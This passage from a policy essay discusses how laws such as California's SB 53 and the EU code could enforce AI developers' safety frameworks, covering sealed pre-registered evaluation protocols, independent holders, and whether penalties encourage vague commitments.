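- The holder must read the protocol when it arrives, because the file might contain only "appropriate evaluations".
- The developer must lodge every version in a numbered public list. Otherwise it could seal ten protocols with ten different limits and later open the convenient one.
- The file needs some random text. Without it, an outsider could work out a short criterion by guessing likely limits and hashing each one.
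- Someone must check that the developer had not already run the test. An embedded evaluator could do this by inspecting the computing logs, which a regulator holding a sealed file could not do alone.

California already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents for five years. Having a copy outside the company as well would matter most in a dispute, when the company might have withdrawn an evaluator's access.

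The public still has to trust whoever holds a sealed protocol. A holder that depends on the developer for its next contract will be reluctant to report a failure. An agency such as the EU's AI Office would be more independent, though it would need staff who could recognise a weak biology test. Developers should also seal no more than they have to. OpenAI could probably have published the level of attack resistance it required of Astra's safeguards without explaining how any safeguard worked.

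### Whether penalties encourage vague frameworks

The main objection to enforcing frameworks by law is that it gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to restrict any model that captures four of 20 networks can be fined if it doesn't, but it could almost never be fined for breaking a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards after a "holistic" assessment. SB 53 lets the developer choose which kind of promise to make.

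There is some evidence that the laws make developers' commitments vaguer. The compliance frameworks appeared after the laws, and OpenAI's leaves out the most demanding promise in its Preparedness Framework. But the laws can't be the only cause. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy in October 2024, before California had passed SB 53, and companies wrote thresholds such as "significantly help" when these carried no legal penalty.

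One answer is to require precision, as the EU code does by asking for measurable tiers. So far, this has had little effect. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", yet the top one depends on what counts as "many" and "hardened". The requirement will only make a difference if the AI Office rejects tiers like that, and the office gained the power to back up a rejection with a fine only four months ago.

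Legislators could also set little or no penalty for departing from a plan if the developer promptly and fully explains the departure, and a large penalty for hiding it. This would make precise promises less risky. Medical journals' guidelines similarly let investigators change an outcome if they disclose the change, which gives honest researchers no reason to write vague plans. SB 53 already forbids materially misleading statements about whether a developer has followed its framework. However, a rich company could treat disclosure as permission to do whatever it liked, so this approach wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous models.

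The more promising approach is to separate the general framework from the specific criteria. A law could let developers keep broad thresholds in their public frameworks but require them to file a precise protocol before testing each new model, and to report the result against it. A company that filed a vague protocol would then break the rule before anyone had seen a score. Someone would still have to decide whether a protocol was precise enough. The UK government's 2023 standard is a workable test: several people with the same information should agree on whether the model has met the threshold. The holder could give three outside experts the protocol and some invented results, and return the protocol to the developer if the experts reached different verdicts.
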